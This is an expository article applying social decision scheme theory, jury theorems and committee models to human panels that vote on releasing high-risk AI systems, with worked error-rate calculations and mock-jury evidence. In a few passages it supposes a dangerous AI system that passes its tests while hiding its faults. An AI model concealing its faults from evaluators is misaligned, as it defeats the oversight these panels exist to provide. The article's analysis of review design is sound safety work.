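# Voting rules on AI release panels: social decision scheme theory and the chance of approving a dangerous system

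## How a panel's opinions become a verdict

Social decision scheme theory is a mathematical account of how groups decide. It is used to calculate the probability of each possible verdict from the opinions members hold before they confer. The psychologist James H. Davis published it in 1973, and other psychologists have since used it to study juries, gambling choices and groups solving puzzles. It applies to any small body that must turn several judgements into one, including a panel that decides whether a developer may release a high-risk AI system.

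A release panel reads a file of evidence, such as test results and the developer's account of its safeguards, and then approves the system or blocks it. For simplicity, we assume that every system is either dangerous or safe and that nobody on the panel knows which. The panel can then make a false approval, which releases a dangerous system, or a false rejection, which blocks a safe one. Individual members can make the same two errors. We define p_D as the probability that a member favours approval when the system is dangerous, and p_S as the probability that a member favours approval when it is safe. A perfect judge would have a p_D of 0 and a p_S of 1.

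Knowing p_D does not settle how often the panel approves dangerous systems, because the way opinions combine matters too. Csaszar and Eklund (2026), in *Revisiting the Unitary Actor Assumption*, give a minimal case: two people who each approve a project half the time will approve it together only 25% of the time if both must agree. If either of them could approve it alone, the figure would be 75%. Davis's name for the rule that does the combining, formal or informal, is a social decision scheme. (Voting theorists use the same phrase for a voting rule that may pick the winner partly by chance, as in *Strategyproof Randomized Social Choice for Restricted Sets of Utility Functions* (2025). That is a separate idea.)

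### From opinions to splits to verdicts

Kerr, MacCoun and Kramer (1996), in *Bias in Judgment*, set out Davis's model in three equations. The first counts the splits. A split is the number of members on each side before discussion, which Davis called a "distinguishable distribution". It leaves out who holds which view. With two options, a panel of n members has n + 1 possible splits, from everyone in favour down to nobody, so a twelve-person jury has 13. With r options the count is

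(n + r − 1)! / (n! (r − 1)!)

where n! means the product of all whole numbers from 1 to n. Give a five-member panel a third option, such as approval with conditions, and the number of splits goes from 6 to 21.

Each split then needs a probability. If every member independently favours approval with probability p, the chance that exactly a of the n members favour it is

n! / (a! (n − a)!) × p^a × (1 − p)^(n − a)

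The fraction is the number of ways to choose the *a* members, and the remaining terms give the chance of any one such arrangement. With more than two options, the multinomial formula replaces this one. Kerr and colleagues list these probabilities in order and label the resulting row π. Getting from individual opinions to π involves only sampling, with no psychological process yet.

The decision matrix, D, contains the theory's psychological assumptions about how groups reach verdicts. It has one row for each split and one column for each verdict. Each entry is the probability that a group starting from that split ends at that verdict, so every row adds up to 1. Under a strict majority rule the entries are all 0 or 1, but in general they can take any value from 0 to 1. If a panel can fail to reach a verdict, D needs another column for the hung panel, and someone must decide beforehand what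 happens to the AI system in that case.

The last equation is P = πD. The probability of a verdict is the probability of each split times the entry for that verdict in the split's row, added up over all the splits.

### A three-member panel by hand

For example, a panel of three might decide by majority, with illustrative values of 0.3 for p_D and 0.8 for p_S. There are four possible splits.

| Split (approve–block) | Probability if dangerous | Probability if safe | D: approve | D: block |
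|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3–0 | 0.027 | 0.512 | 1 | 0 |
| 2–1 | 0.189 | 0.384 | 1 | 0 |
| 1–2 | 0.441 | 0.096 | 0 | 1 |
| 0–3 | 0.343 | 0.008 | 0 | 1 |

The 0.189, for instance, is 3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.7, because any of the three members could be the lone objector, and each case has probability 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.7. The panel approves a dangerous system with probability 0.027 + 0.189 = 0.216 and blocks a safe one with probability 0.096 + 0.008 = 0.104. A single reviewer would make these errors with probabilities 0.3 and 0.2, so the panel makes both less often.

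It does so because a majority rule exaggerates whichever opinion is already more common, and here the more common opinion is the right one. Kerr and colleagues illustrate the effect with the 1992 US presidential election, in which Clinton's 6-point lead over Bush among voters became a 37-point lead in the electoral college. The same effect can make a panel more likely to err. Suppose a system passes its tests while hiding its faults, so that p_D is 0.6. Three members voting by majority would approve it 65% of the time, and eleven members 75% of the time. Enlarging a majority panel therefore helps only when the typical member is more likely to be right than wrong about the system.

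### The official rule and the scheme a group follows

Kerr and colleagues use D to cover everything that happens between the members' private opinions and the verdict, including what people remember and bring up, who persuades whom, and who gives way to keep the peace. The voting rule in the panel's charter is one of these influences, and they warn against treating D as that rule alone.

Their sample matrices for an eleven-member jury show how much the scheme can matter. Suppose nine members favour conviction and two favour acquittal. Under a simple majority scheme, the jury convicts with certainty. Under a proportionality scheme, where each side's chance of prevailing equals its share of the members, the probability of conviction is 0.82. (A group that always adopted the view of one randomly chosen member would behave this way.) Under an equiprobability scheme, where every option with at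 least one advocate has the same chance, the probability is 0.50. Under a scheme that strongly favours acquittal, it is 0.23. Under a "truth wins" scheme, where any one advocate of the right answer can prove it to the others, it is zero if that answer is acquittal.

Of these, the majority scheme and its close variants had the widest empirical support when Kerr and colleagues reviewed the field, and they knew of no study in which strict proportionality fitted. They also report the psychologist Patrick Laughlin's explanation of why groups differ. When members share a standard for checking an answer, as in simple mathematics, one member who has the correct answer can persuade the rest. When they have no such standard, as with questions of taste or politics, they rely on how many members hold each view. An AI release panel probably meets both kinds of question. A reviewer who can reproduce a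 dangerous output in front of colleagues is in Laughlin's first situation, and one who only suspects that the tests missed something is closer to the second.

If the three-member panel formally decides by majority, but a lone dissenter persuades the other two one time in five, whichever side the dissenter is on, both errors become more common. False approvals rise from 21.6% to 26.6% and false rejections from 10.4% to 16.2%. False approvals rise because, when a system is dangerous, the lone dissenter is more than twice as likely to support it as to oppose it (0.441 against 0.189). If only objectors can persuade the others, and always do, approval in effect requires unanimity. False approvals then fall to 2.7%, but false rejections rise to 48.8%.

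Researchers cannot see D directly, so they infer it. They record members' opinions before discussion, work out what each candidate matrix would predict, and compare the predictions with the groups' actual verdicts. Hopthrow and Hulbert (2005), in *The Effect of Group Decision Making on Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, did this with 132 students in groups of six. Each student could cooperate or defect in a game in which defecting always earned the individual more points, although everyone did better if all cooperated than if all defected. Students privately noted their intended choice, then discussed the game as a group and settled on a joint recommendation. Some groups began with a version in which few points were at stake, others with a version in which the differences between payoffs were ten times larger. Hopthrow and Hulbert expected large personal gains to make the case for cooperating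 harder to demonstrate.

| | Small payoff differences | Large payoff differences |
|---|---|---|
| Members privately favouring cooperation | 31% | 46% |
| Groups that chose full cooperation | 80% | 27% |
| Prediction if one advocate suffices | 89% | 98% |
| Prediction if two advocates suffice | 59% | 85% |
| Prediction if the majority wins, ties at random | 17% | 43% |

The members of the small-payoff groups were less inclined to cooperate, and yet their groups cooperated far more often. No single scheme can account for both columns. Hopthrow and Hulbert rejected the majority scheme for the small payoffs, and it was the only one of the three to survive for the large ones. So the scheme that best described the groups changed when the payoffs did. (Hopthrow and Hulbert also told some groups that the game had a correct solution and others that it had none. This made no significant difference,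 and they pooled the two kinds of group when they compared schemes.)

However, this comparison included only 21 groups, and the pattern held only in the first round of play. The small-payoff condition had ten groups, too few to distinguish "one advocate suffices" from "two advocates suffice". Passing such a test means only that a scheme was not rejected, and a matrix that nobody tried might fit better.

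A shortage of data is a general problem for the method. Emamgholizadeh, Delić and Ricci (2023), in *Predicting Group Choices from Group Profiles*, agree with Davis that the scheme should come from observation, but they had only 79 groups, each choosing a travel destination, and added synthetic groups to train their statistical model. A release panel would supply far fewer cases. Its members would also need to write down their opinions before talking, or nobody could reconstruct how they were initially split.

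### Where the theory came from and what it is for

The idea of predicting a group from its members is older than Davis's article. Lorge and Solomon (1955), in *Two Models of Group Behavior in the Solution of Eureka-Type Problems*, re-examined an experiment by Marjorie Shaw that other researchers had often cited as proof that people solve problems better together. Shaw gave puzzles such as river crossings to 21 individuals and to five groups of four. Lorge and Solomon asked whether the groups' success required any special effect of working together, or whether a group might simply succeed whenever it has a member who could have solved the puzzle alone. In that case, if a proportion p of individuals can solve it, a group of n succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n.

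On the first puzzle, 3 of 21 individuals succeeded, which gives a prediction of 46% for groups of four, and three of the five groups solved it. On the third, the prediction was 33% and two of the five groups succeeded. No individual solved the second puzzle, so the model predicted that no group would, but three did. Five groups per puzzle is too few to give more than weak evidence for or against the formula, but it is still used, as the truth-wins scheme. It also describes a release panel on which any one member who sees the danger can convince the rest. With a p_D of 0.3, at least one of three members will oppose a dangerous system 97.3% of the time.

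Lorge and Solomon also modelled puzzles with two stages, where one member may be able to do only the first and another only the second, so that together they solve what neither could alone. This model is a problem for any theory that predicts a group's decision only from how its members initially split. It closely reproduced Shaw's results when Lorge and Solomon assumed plausible shares for each type of person, though they chose those shares partly to fit her results. Similarly, three reviewers on a panel may each know part of the case against a system and still privately favour approval. The split is 3–0 for approval, just as it would be if none of them knew anything against the system, but the chance that discussion ends in a block surely differs between the two cases.

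Davis studied the problem in his 1961 doctoral thesis, *Models for the Classification of Problems and the Prediction of Group Problem-Solving*, using word puzzles and groups of people who had not worked together before. His 1973 article extended the approach from puzzles with a right answer to many kinds of group decision.

In *A primer of social decision scheme theory*, Stasser (1999) names two problems that the theory is meant to address. The first is how individual contributions combine into a group response. The second, which Stasser calls the "sparse data problem", is what observations from one set of circumstances imply for circumstances where nobody has data. Stasser also advises researchers to state their models precisely and test them against rivals, as Hopthrow and Hulbert later did.

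Data on AI release panels are sparse, and no published study appears to apply Davis's theory to the people who approve AI systems for release. The closest recent work concerns panels whose members are themselves AI models. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) deals with how many approving votes such a committee should require. *Vibe Coding on Trial* (2026) deals with committees of models that must all agree before database code passes. Any statement about how a human release panel would perform under a given rule is therefore an inference, partly from the arithmetic and partly from juries, laboratory groups and other committees.

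### Two simplifying assumptions

The inference assumes that members judge independently. The formula for π treats each opinion as a separate draw with the same probability, so one reviewer missing a danger does not change the chance that the next will miss it too. This is unlikely to be true of reviewers who read the same file, written by the same developer.

The effect appears in the worked example if half of all dangerous systems are easy to recognise, with a p_D of 0.1, and half are hard, with a p_D of 0.5. The average is still 0.3, but a three-member majority now approves dangerous systems 26.4% of the time instead of 21.6%, and a panel that needs unanimity to approve does so 6.3% of the time instead of 2.7%. Both rates rise because the members, though individually no worse on average, now tend to fail on the same systems. The rate under unanimity rises proportionately more because that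 rule relies on at least one member noticing what the others miss.

The other assumption is that members' preferences are fixed when the rule is applied. Members can still change their minds in discussion, since an inferred D already includes the effects of persuasion. The assumption becomes a problem when one D is replaced with another and everything else is held constant, as in every comparison of voting rules on paper. Kerr and colleagues distinguish cases in which information changes only what individuals think from cases in which it also changes how the group reaches its decision, which they say need a different analysis. Conversely, changing the voting rule can change how individuals act. A reviewer who knows that one objection blocks release may object less often than a reviewer whose vote is one among five, or may read the file more carefully. p_D and p_S then change with D, and a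 calculation that changes only D gives the wrong error rates.

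## A five-member panel under different approval rules

If members judge independently and the rule does not change how they judge, the rules can be compared by calculation alone. In this illustrative example, each of the five members has a 0.25 chance of approving a dangerous system (p_D) and a 0.8 chance of approving a safe one (p_S). *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* uses the same values to plot its model.

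Suppose the panel approves a system when at least k of the five members do. The probability of approval is then the sum of the binomial terms from k up to 5. For a majority (k = 3) and a dangerous system, this gives

10 × 0.25³ × 0.75² + 5 × 0.25⁴ × 0.75 + 0.25⁵ = 0.0879 + 0.0146 + 0.0010 = 0.1035

Changing k, or putting 0.8 in place of 0.25 (and 0.2 in place of 0.75), gives the rest of the table.

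| Approvals needed | Dangerous systems approved | Safe systems approved |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of five | 76.3% | 99.97% |
| Two | 36.7% | 99.3% |
| Three (majority) | 10.4% | 94.2% |
| Four | 1.6% | 73.7% |
| All five (unanimity to approve) | 0.1% | 32.8% |

Only the majority rule makes both errors less common than they would be with a single reviewer. Each of the other rules makes one error less common and the other more common. Raising the number of votes required for approval from three to four prevents about 9 false approvals per hundred dangerous systems and adds about 20 false rejections per hundred safe ones. Raising it from four to five prevents only another 1.5 false approvals per hundred dangerous systems and adds 41 false rejections per hundred safe ones. But this second change divides the false approval rate by 16, which could matter a great deal if a single false approval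 would be a disaster.

### Hung panels and defaults

In the table, a system is blocked whenever it gets fewer than k votes. A panel that works by a consensus rule may instead reach no verdict. In one plausible decision matrix for such a panel, a lone dissenter gives way but two dissenters hold out. The panel then approves at splits of 5–0 and 4–1, blocks at 1–4 and 0–5, and reaches no verdict at 3–2 and 2–3. A stricter matrix requires unanimity for either verdict, so the panel reaches one only at 5–0 and 0–5.

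| Scheme and type of system | Approved | Blocked | Hung |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus, dangerous | 1.6% | 63.3% | 35.2% |
| Consensus, safe | 73.7% | 0.7% | 25.6% |
| Unanimity for either verdict, dangerous | 0.1% | 23.7% | 76.2% |
| Unanimity for either verdict, safe | 32.8% | 0.03% | 67.2% |

A consensus panel's error rates depend heavily on what happens to a system when the panel deadlocks. If the default is to block, they are the same as under a four-of-five rule. If the default is to release, 36.7% of dangerous systems are approved, the same as under a two-of-five rule, because two supporters are then enough to prevent a block. The default matters even more when either verdict requires unanimity. The false approval rate is then 0.1% if deadlocked systems are blocked and 76.3% if they are released. A charter that requires a unanimous decision therefore leaves most of the risk undetermined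 unless it also specifies what happens after a deadlock.

Goodin and List (2003), in *Special Majorities Rationalized*, name the two kinds of rule. Under an asymmetrical special-majority rule, one option wins by default unless the other reaches the threshold. Under a symmetrical one, either option must reach the same threshold to win, and often neither does. They prove that no rule can give minorities a veto, treat both options alike and avoid deadlock when one side has more votes, though any two of these are possible together. Simple majority lacks the minority veto, a symmetrical rule can deadlock, and an asymmetrical rule favours the default.

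They add that anyone who proposes an asymmetrical rule must justify which option it favours and how strongly. In criminal law, the presumption of innocence provides that justification. A release panel that blocks by default presumes that a system is dangerous, and the size of the majority it requires for approval should reflect how much worse a false approval is than a false rejection.

An organisation could also avoid defaults by replacing a hung panel with five new reviewers until a panel reaches a decision. Under the consensus scheme, it would then approve 2.4% of dangerous systems and 99.1% of safe ones. No row of the first table comes close to matching this on both errors. A dangerous system would need about one and a half panels on average. These figures assume that each new panel is independent of the last, but if the first panel hung because the evidence was ambiguous, its replacement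 will be reading the same evidence.

### Choosing a threshold from the costs

To choose between the rules, one needs to know how common dangerous systems are and how much worse one error is than the other. The cost ratio, κ, combines the two:

κ = (odds that a system is dangerous) × (cost of a false approval ÷ cost of a false rejection)

The quantity to minimise is then the loss:

loss = false rejection rate + κ × false approval rate

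At a κ of 1, both rates count equally. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* gives deployment gates and safety reviews as examples of decisions where κ is likely to be well above 1. (Statistical labels are best avoided here. That paper calls a false approval a type I error, while some of the older work calls it type II.)

| Approvals needed | Loss at κ = 1 | Loss at κ = 10 | Loss at κ = 100 |
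|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of five | 0.76 | 7.63 | 76.3 |
| Two | 0.37 | 3.68 | 36.7 |
| Three | **0.16** | 1.09 | 10.4 |
| Four | 0.28 | **0.42** | 1.83 |
| All five | 0.67 | 0.68 | **0.77** |

There is a short way to find where the best rule changes. Raising the threshold from three votes to four makes a difference only when exactly three members approve. In those cases the panel used to approve and now blocks. This is a gain if the system is dangerous and a loss if it is safe. The stricter rule is therefore better when κ times the probability of exactly three approvals for a dangerous system exceeds the same probability for a safe one:

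κ > 0.2048 ÷ 0.0879 ≈ 2.3

The same reasoning for exactly four approvals gives the point where unanimity overtakes four of five:

κ > 0.4096 ÷ 0.0146 ≈ 28

Each switch point is 12 times the one before, because changing one member's vote from "block" to "approve" makes the evidence for safety 12 times stronger (0.8/0.25 × 0.75/0.2). Requiring a majority is best when κ is between about 0.19 and 2.3. Requiring two approvals is best between about 0.016 and 0.19, and requiring only one is best below that.

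The highest switch point is at about 336. Above it, even five approvals are too weak as evidence of safety, and the panel would do better to block every system without reading the file. Anyone who thinks false approvals are this harmful needs better reviewers or more of them, since no voting rule for these five will be strict enough.

A κ of 10 could mean that one in ten of the systems that reach the panel is dangerous (odds of 1 to 9) and that a false approval is 90 times as bad as a false rejection. The best rule is then to require four of five votes for approval. With the same odds, unanimity becomes best only when a false approval is more than about 250 times as bad. If only one system in a hundred is dangerous, that threshold rises to about 2,800 times, because nearly all the extra systems that a stricter rule blocks are then safe.

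Nobody is likely to know κ precisely. A panel may learn that a system it released was dangerous, but it is less likely to learn that a system it blocked was safe. The harm from a false approval is even harder to quantify. A rough range may be enough, since four of five is the best rule for this panel at any κ from 2.3 to 28. If the plausible range is 10 to 100, the panel cannot choose between requiring four votes and five by calculation alone.

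### Committees, hierarchies and polyarchies

This way of comparing rules comes from economics. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, studied organisations that must accept or reject projects, some profitable and some unprofitable. In a committee, every member evaluates every project, and a project needs at least k approvals. In a hierarchy, each level sees only the projects that the level below approved, so a project needs everyone's approval. In a polyarchy, a project that one unit rejects goes to another, so a single approval is enough. With the same members, a polyarchy accepts the most projects, both profitable and unprofitable, and a hierarchy accepts the fewest.

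The parameter β in their model is the same quantity as κ. They prove that a simple majority is the best rule when β is 1 and members are equally prone to both errors. As the mix of projects gets worse, β rises, and so does the best threshold.

Better reviewers can justify a looser rule, because a strict threshold partly compensates for unreliable reviewers. If reviewers are equally prone to both errors and β is above 1, the best threshold falls towards a majority as they improve. If the five reviewers had a p_D of 0.1 and a p_S of 0.9, majority would be the best rule until κ reached 9, instead of 2.3, and unanimity would not be worthwhile until κ reached 729.

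The best threshold also rises with the size of the committee, but by less than the number of members added. At a κ of 30, the five-member panel should require unanimity, while a panel of eleven members of the same quality should require eight votes. The larger panel would then approve 84% of safe systems, against 33% for the five-member panel, and 0.12% of dangerous ones, against 0.10%. So an organisation that can afford more reviewers, and can find ones who do not share each other's errors, can reject far fewer safe systems with nearly the same protection. If all eleven members had to agree, they would approve only 8.6% of safe systems.

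Sah and Stiglitz also count the number of evaluations, which the table of error rates leaves out. A committee of five always carries out five. A hierarchy of five reviewers reaches the same verdicts as a committee that needs unanimity, but the process stops at the first refusal. With the figures used here, a dangerous system would take 1.3 evaluations on average and a safe one 3.4. However, a hierarchy takes longer to approve a system because the five reviews happen one after another, whereas committee members can all read the file at once.

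An AI release process might work like the polyarchy without its designers intending it, if a developer can take a blocked system to another panel. When either of two five-member panels can approve a system by majority, 19.6% of dangerous systems get through, instead of 10.4% with one panel. With three panels, 28% get through, even though each panel follows its own rule correctly.

The analysis so far treats members as interchangeable. When they differ, Csaszar and Eklund find that a group values each project approximately as its least favourable member does if it needs unanimity, and as its most favourable member does if any one approval is enough. Appointing one very cautious reviewer therefore changes a unanimity panel much more than a majority panel.

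### Condorcet's theorem and shared bias

The Marquis de Condorcet published the first jury theorem in 1785, showing that a majority can be more reliable than its members. Grofman, Owen and Feld (1983) describe the central question of later work as how likely a group is to be right, given its members' competence, its decision rule and its size. Condorcet's theorem covers majority rule. It says that if members vote independently and each has the same probability, above one half, of being right, the probability of a correct majority rises as members are added (keeping the number odd) and approaches 1.

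With the figures used here, false approvals under majority rule fall from 25% for a single reviewer to 15.6% for three, 10.4% for five and 3.4% for eleven. False rejections fall from 20% to 10.4%, 5.8% and 1.2% for the same panel sizes. Each vote is roughly like tossing a coin biased towards the truth, and with more tosses, most are less likely to come up wrong.

Being right more than half the time overall is not enough for members of a release panel. *Jury Theorems*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, also gives a version of the jury theorem in which members must do better than chance both when the system is dangerous and when it is safe. Suppose that one system in ten is dangerous, that p_S is still 0.8, and that dangerous systems hide their faults well enough that p_D is 0.6. A single reviewer then judges about 76% of all systems correctly, and a majority of five judges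 about 88% correctly. Yet the panel approves 68% of the dangerous systems, while a single reviewer would approve 60%. An organisation that monitored only the overall success rate would conclude that the panel was working well.

Majority rule again exaggerates the more common opinion, which here is the wrong one. Kerr and colleagues compare the effect to tossing a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. In 1,000 tosses, heads will almost certainly be in the majority. Stricter rules reduce the problem but don't eliminate it. When p_D is 0.6, the panel approves 34% of dangerous systems if at least four of the five members must vote to approve and 8% if all five must, compared with 1.6% and 0.1% in the first table.

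How much a majority rule amplifies a bias depends on how reliable the members were without it. Suppose a developer's good reputation, which the panel is supposed to ignore, adds ten percentage points to p_D. If p_D rises from 0.5 to 0.6, the majority panel's false approval rate rises by 18 points. If p_D rises from 0.05 to 0.15, the rate rises by only 2.5 points. The increase is larger in the first case because the members are more often close to an even split, where one changed vote can reverse the verdict.

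The evidence from actual groups is mixed. Kerr and colleagues looked for studies that compared individuals and groups on the same bias, and found fewer than 30, covering 15 biases. Some groups exaggerated their members' bias, some reduced it and some reproduced it. Exaggeration was the most common result, but not by enough to call it the rule. Kerr and colleagues argue that results should vary in this way because they depend on the social decision scheme as well as on the bias. For example, if a panel of five with a p_D of 0.6 followed an equiprobability scheme, in which every option with at least one supporter is equally likely to be chosen, it would approve 53% of dangerous systems, compared with 60% for a single reviewer.

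Condorcet's other premise, independence, is also hard to satisfy. Secret ballots stop members from influencing one another's votes, but *Jury Theorems* points out that the votes are still not statistically independent when members have all seen the same evidence. One can restore independence in theory by considering only cases where the evidence is equally misleading, but members may well be wrong more than half the time in those cases, which would violate the competence premise. *Jury Theorems* calls this a fundamental tension between the two premises. It concludes that larger groups can plausibly be more reliable, but rejects the idea that very large groups become infallible.

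### A test with people

Sorkin, West and Robinson (1998) compared voting rules experimentally in *Group Performance Depends on the Majority Rule*. Each member of a group of five or seven saw a noisy display and voted on whether it contained a signal. The votes were combined into a group decision under rules ranging from simple majority to unanimity. Groups performed best under simple majority and worse as the required majority grew. A mathematical model of an idealised group showed the same pattern.

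The rules rank in the same order for the five-member release panel if dangerous and safe systems are equally common and the two errors are equally harmful (κ = 1). The panel is then right 91.9% of the time under majority rule, 86.1% under four of five and 66.3% under unanimity. A single reviewer would be right 77.5% of the time, so requiring unanimity makes the panel less accurate than one of its members. At κ = 100, however, unanimity is the best of the five rules despite its poor accuracy, so the experiment is a weak argument against strict rules where false approvals are very harmful.

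The experiment also produced evidence against the assumption that members' judgements stay fixed, because some members became more willing to vote yes when the rule became stricter. They may have been compensating for the higher threshold, a response that Sah and Stiglitz exclude by treating each member's error rates as given. In the release panel, a similar adjustment could raise p_D from 0.25 to 0.4 and p_S from 0.8 to 0.9, leaving members about as good at telling dangerous systems from safe ones. Under unanimity, the panel would then approve 1.0% of dangerous systems, about ten times the figure in the table, and 59% of safe ones instead of 33%. This would remove most of the extra protection that unanimity offered over a four-of-five rule.

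## Mock juries under different voting rules

Researchers can use juries to test the theory on groups whose members argue before they decide. Federal courts and most US states bar researchers from the jury room, so much of the evidence comes from mock juries, in which students or volunteers hear a staged trial, deliberate and return a verdict. Between 1970 and 1972 the US Supreme Court ruled that states could use juries of fewer than twelve people and accept non-unanimous verdicts. *Jury Decision Making* (Devine, Clayton and colleagues, 2001), a review of 206 studies of deliberating juries, traces the research on voting rules to these rulings and to Davis's 1973 article, which gave psychologists a way to compare the rules.

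### The assigned rule and the scheme juries followed

In *The decision processes of 6- and 12-person mock juries* (Davis, Kerr and colleagues, 1975), 720 college students listened to a simulated rape trial and deliberated in juries of six or twelve. Some juries had to reach a unanimous verdict, while others needed only a two-thirds majority. Neither the rule nor the size of the jury had a significant effect on the verdicts, but the two-thirds juries finished sooner and took fewer polls.

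Davis and colleagues found that the verdicts were best predicted by a decision matrix in which an initial two-thirds majority wins, and they could confidently reject several others. Half of the experimental conditions required unanimity, so if a two-thirds scheme fits the results as a whole, minorities in the juries that needed unanimity must usually have given way.

The experiment provides limited evidence about the effect of the voting rule because the juries' verdicts hardly varied. When almost every jury reaches the same verdict under either rule, a real effect of the rule is hard to detect. The usual verdict was presumably an acquittal, since individual students voted guilty more often than juries did. The sample was also small, because 720 students make at most 120 juries, and the researchers divided these among four conditions.

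In a further experiment, published in 1976, Norbert Kerr, Davis and their colleagues varied the voting rule and the definition of reasonable doubt that jurors heard. Juries that did not need unanimity again took fewer polls, and they also hung less often. Devine and colleagues found eleven studies that compared voting rules, and these differences in time, polls and hung juries recur across them. They conclude that the rule has a small but real effect, probably confined to cases where the evidence does not clearly favour either side.

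They also pooled the results of many studies and grouped the juries by their initial split, which gives an observed decision matrix. These are the percentages for 1,662 juries of six.

| Initial split (convict–acquit) | Convicted | Acquitted | Hung |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6–0 | 98.1% | 0% | 1.9% |
| 5–1 | 82.9% | 3.0% | 14.0% |
| 4–2 | 44.9% | 19.7% | 35.3% |
| 3–3 | 14.8% | 51.9% | 33.3% |
| 2–4 | 3.5% | 79.4% | 17.2% |
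| 1–5 | 0.5% | 92.2% | 7.3% |
| 0–6 | 0% | 97.9% | 2.1% |

Applying a voting rule only to the jurors' initial opinions in the same 1,662 juries gives very different results from what those juries did.

| | Convicted | Acquitted | Hung |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial opinions counted under unanimity | 3.1% | 5.8% | 91.0% |
| Initial opinions counted under two-thirds | 35.0% | 38.1% | 26.9% |
| What the juries did | 25.9% | 51.4% | 22.7% |

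On the mechanical reading, a change from two-thirds to unanimity more than triples the number of hung juries and nearly abolishes verdicts. The actual juries worked under a mixture of rules, so neither prediction applies to all of them, but fewer than a quarter hung. (Researchers assembled some of the juries to have a particular split, so the overall percentages do not show how often each verdict would occur naturally.)

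The mechanical reading fails mainly because majorities persuade dissenters or wear them down. In 357 of the juries, one juror disagreed with the other five. The majority won 314 times, the jury hung 37 times, and the lone juror converted the others 6 times. Under a unanimity rule, a lone dissenter can prevent a verdict, but few seem to do so.

The five-member release panel in the previous section approved only 0.1% of dangerous systems when all five had to agree, but that figure assumes that a lone objector never gives way. If lone objectors gave way 85% of the time, the panel would approve 1.3% of dangerous systems under the same unanimity rule, close to the 1.6% for a four-of-five rule.

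Real juries usually follow their early majorities too. In the 1950s, Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel interviewed jurors from 225 trials to reconstruct their first ballots, and found that the side with a majority on that ballot won more than 90% of the time. In their larger sample of criminal trials, 5.6% of juries hung where the law required unanimity and 3.1% where it allowed majority verdicts. Courts with different rules may differ in other ways, but this gap is in the same direction as in the experiments and much smaller than the mechanical prediction.

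However, some juries discuss the evidence at length before their first ballot, and that discussion may produce the majority that goes on to win. The 90% figure therefore probably understates how much discussion changes opinions.

### How the rule changes the deliberation

Reid Hastie, Steven Penrod and Nancy Pennington published the most detailed comparison of deliberations in their 1983 book *Inside the Jury*. Saltzburg (1985), in *Understanding the Jury with the Help of Social Science*, describes their experiment and reprints its main results. The three researchers recruited 69 juries of twelve from the jury pools of three Massachusetts counties and showed them a filmed re-enactment of a real murder trial. The defendant had stabbed a man outside a bar after a quarrel and claimed self-defence. To reach a verdict, 23 juries had to be unanimous, 23 needed ten votes and 23 needed eight.

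| Votes needed | First-degree murder | Second-degree murder | Manslaughter | Hung | Average minutes of deliberation | Average holdouts at the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 of 12 | 0 | 13 | 7 | 3 | 138 | 0 |
| 10 of 12 | 5 | 13 | 5 | 0 | 103 | 1.6 |
| 8 of 12 | 1 | 13 | 8 | 1 | 75 | 2.9 |

No jury acquitted the defendant. Under each voting rule, thirteen juries chose second-degree murder, but the juries that needed eight votes took little more than half as long as those that had to be unanimous. Too few juries hung to conclude much from their numbers.

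Most of these juries cannot have started with a majority for any verdict, so early majorities cannot explain the verdicts they reached. Jurors' initial preferences were split among four verdicts, none of which was favoured by more than a third of jurors in any group. If jurors were assigned at random, only about 2% of the eight-vote juries would have started with eight people in agreement, but 22 of the 23 reached a verdict. About a quarter of jurors initially favoured second-degree murder, fewer than favoured manslaughter. Even so, 39 of the 69 juries chose it, perhaps because it lies between the other two kinds of homicide in severity and suited jurors willing to compromise.

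Hastie, Penrod and Pennington considered first-degree murder a clearly excessive verdict, and only juries that did not need unanimity returned it. This is weak evidence for unanimity, partly because the ten-vote group happened to start with more jurors who favoured that verdict (28%, against 21% in the unanimous group). Among juries that began with four to six such jurors, four of the ten juries in the ten-vote group convicted of first-degree murder, while none of the five unanimous juries did. If the rule made no difference, all four convictions would still fall in the ten-vote group about 15% of the time.

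The recordings of the discussions gave clearer results. In juries that did not need unanimity, members of small factions spoke less and large factions gained supporters faster. These juries also voted earlier and were slightly more likely to be "verdict-driven", with jurors taking sides at the start and arguing for their verdicts. In an "evidence-driven" jury, members try to work out together what happened before they turn to the verdict. Unanimous juries sometimes changed direction late in deliberation, which a jury that stops once eight members agree has less chance to do.

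Saltzburg doubts that these differences come from the rule alone. Almost all the jurors had served before and knew that American juries normally must be unanimous. Nobody told them why they were using a different rule, so they may have assumed that the researchers wanted them to stop as soon as they had enough votes. He would have liked a test in which jurors were told that reaching the threshold is no reason to stop and that both sides must consider each other's views. A release panel could combine such an instruction with any threshold, though this experiment did not test its effect.

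Jurors who did not need unanimity rated their deliberations as less careful and less serious. Yet members of the ten-vote juries were the most confident in their verdicts, and even their dissenters were more confident than members of unanimous juries. A release panel's confidence in its decision is therefore a poor guide to how thoroughly it discussed the system.

Procedure can also change the verdict when the initial split and the voting rule stay the same. Tatsuya Kameda and Shinkichi Sugimori assembled six-member juries for a capital case, each initially split 4–2. Half of the juries first met in two groups of three, with both minority members in the same group, where they formed a majority. Devine and colleagues report that the juries that met as one body usually chose the death penalty, while those that began in subgroups never did and usually deadlocked. Similarly, if a release panel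 sends its two most doubtful members to a technical subcommittee, the majority may find it harder to win them over. The order in which members announce their votes can also affect the verdict.

### Who has to prove what

In the matrix for six-member juries, jurors who favour acquittal are more likely to prevail than an equal number who favour conviction, a pattern psychologists call the leniency asymmetry. Four jurors who favour acquittal prevail 79% of the time, compared with 45% for four who favour conviction. A jury that starts evenly divided acquits more than three times as often as it convicts.

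Robert MacCoun and Norbert Kerr established the pattern in 1988 by combining 12 studies. Initial two-thirds majorities for acquittal won 94% of the time, while equally large majorities for conviction won 67% of the time. Across studies, the acquittal figure ranged from 91% to 100% and the conviction figure from 0% to 100%. Devine and colleagues extended the analysis and concluded that a reliable conviction requires an initial majority of between three-quarters and five-sixths. The two-thirds scheme from 1975 therefore seems to overstate the chances of the side that wants to convict.

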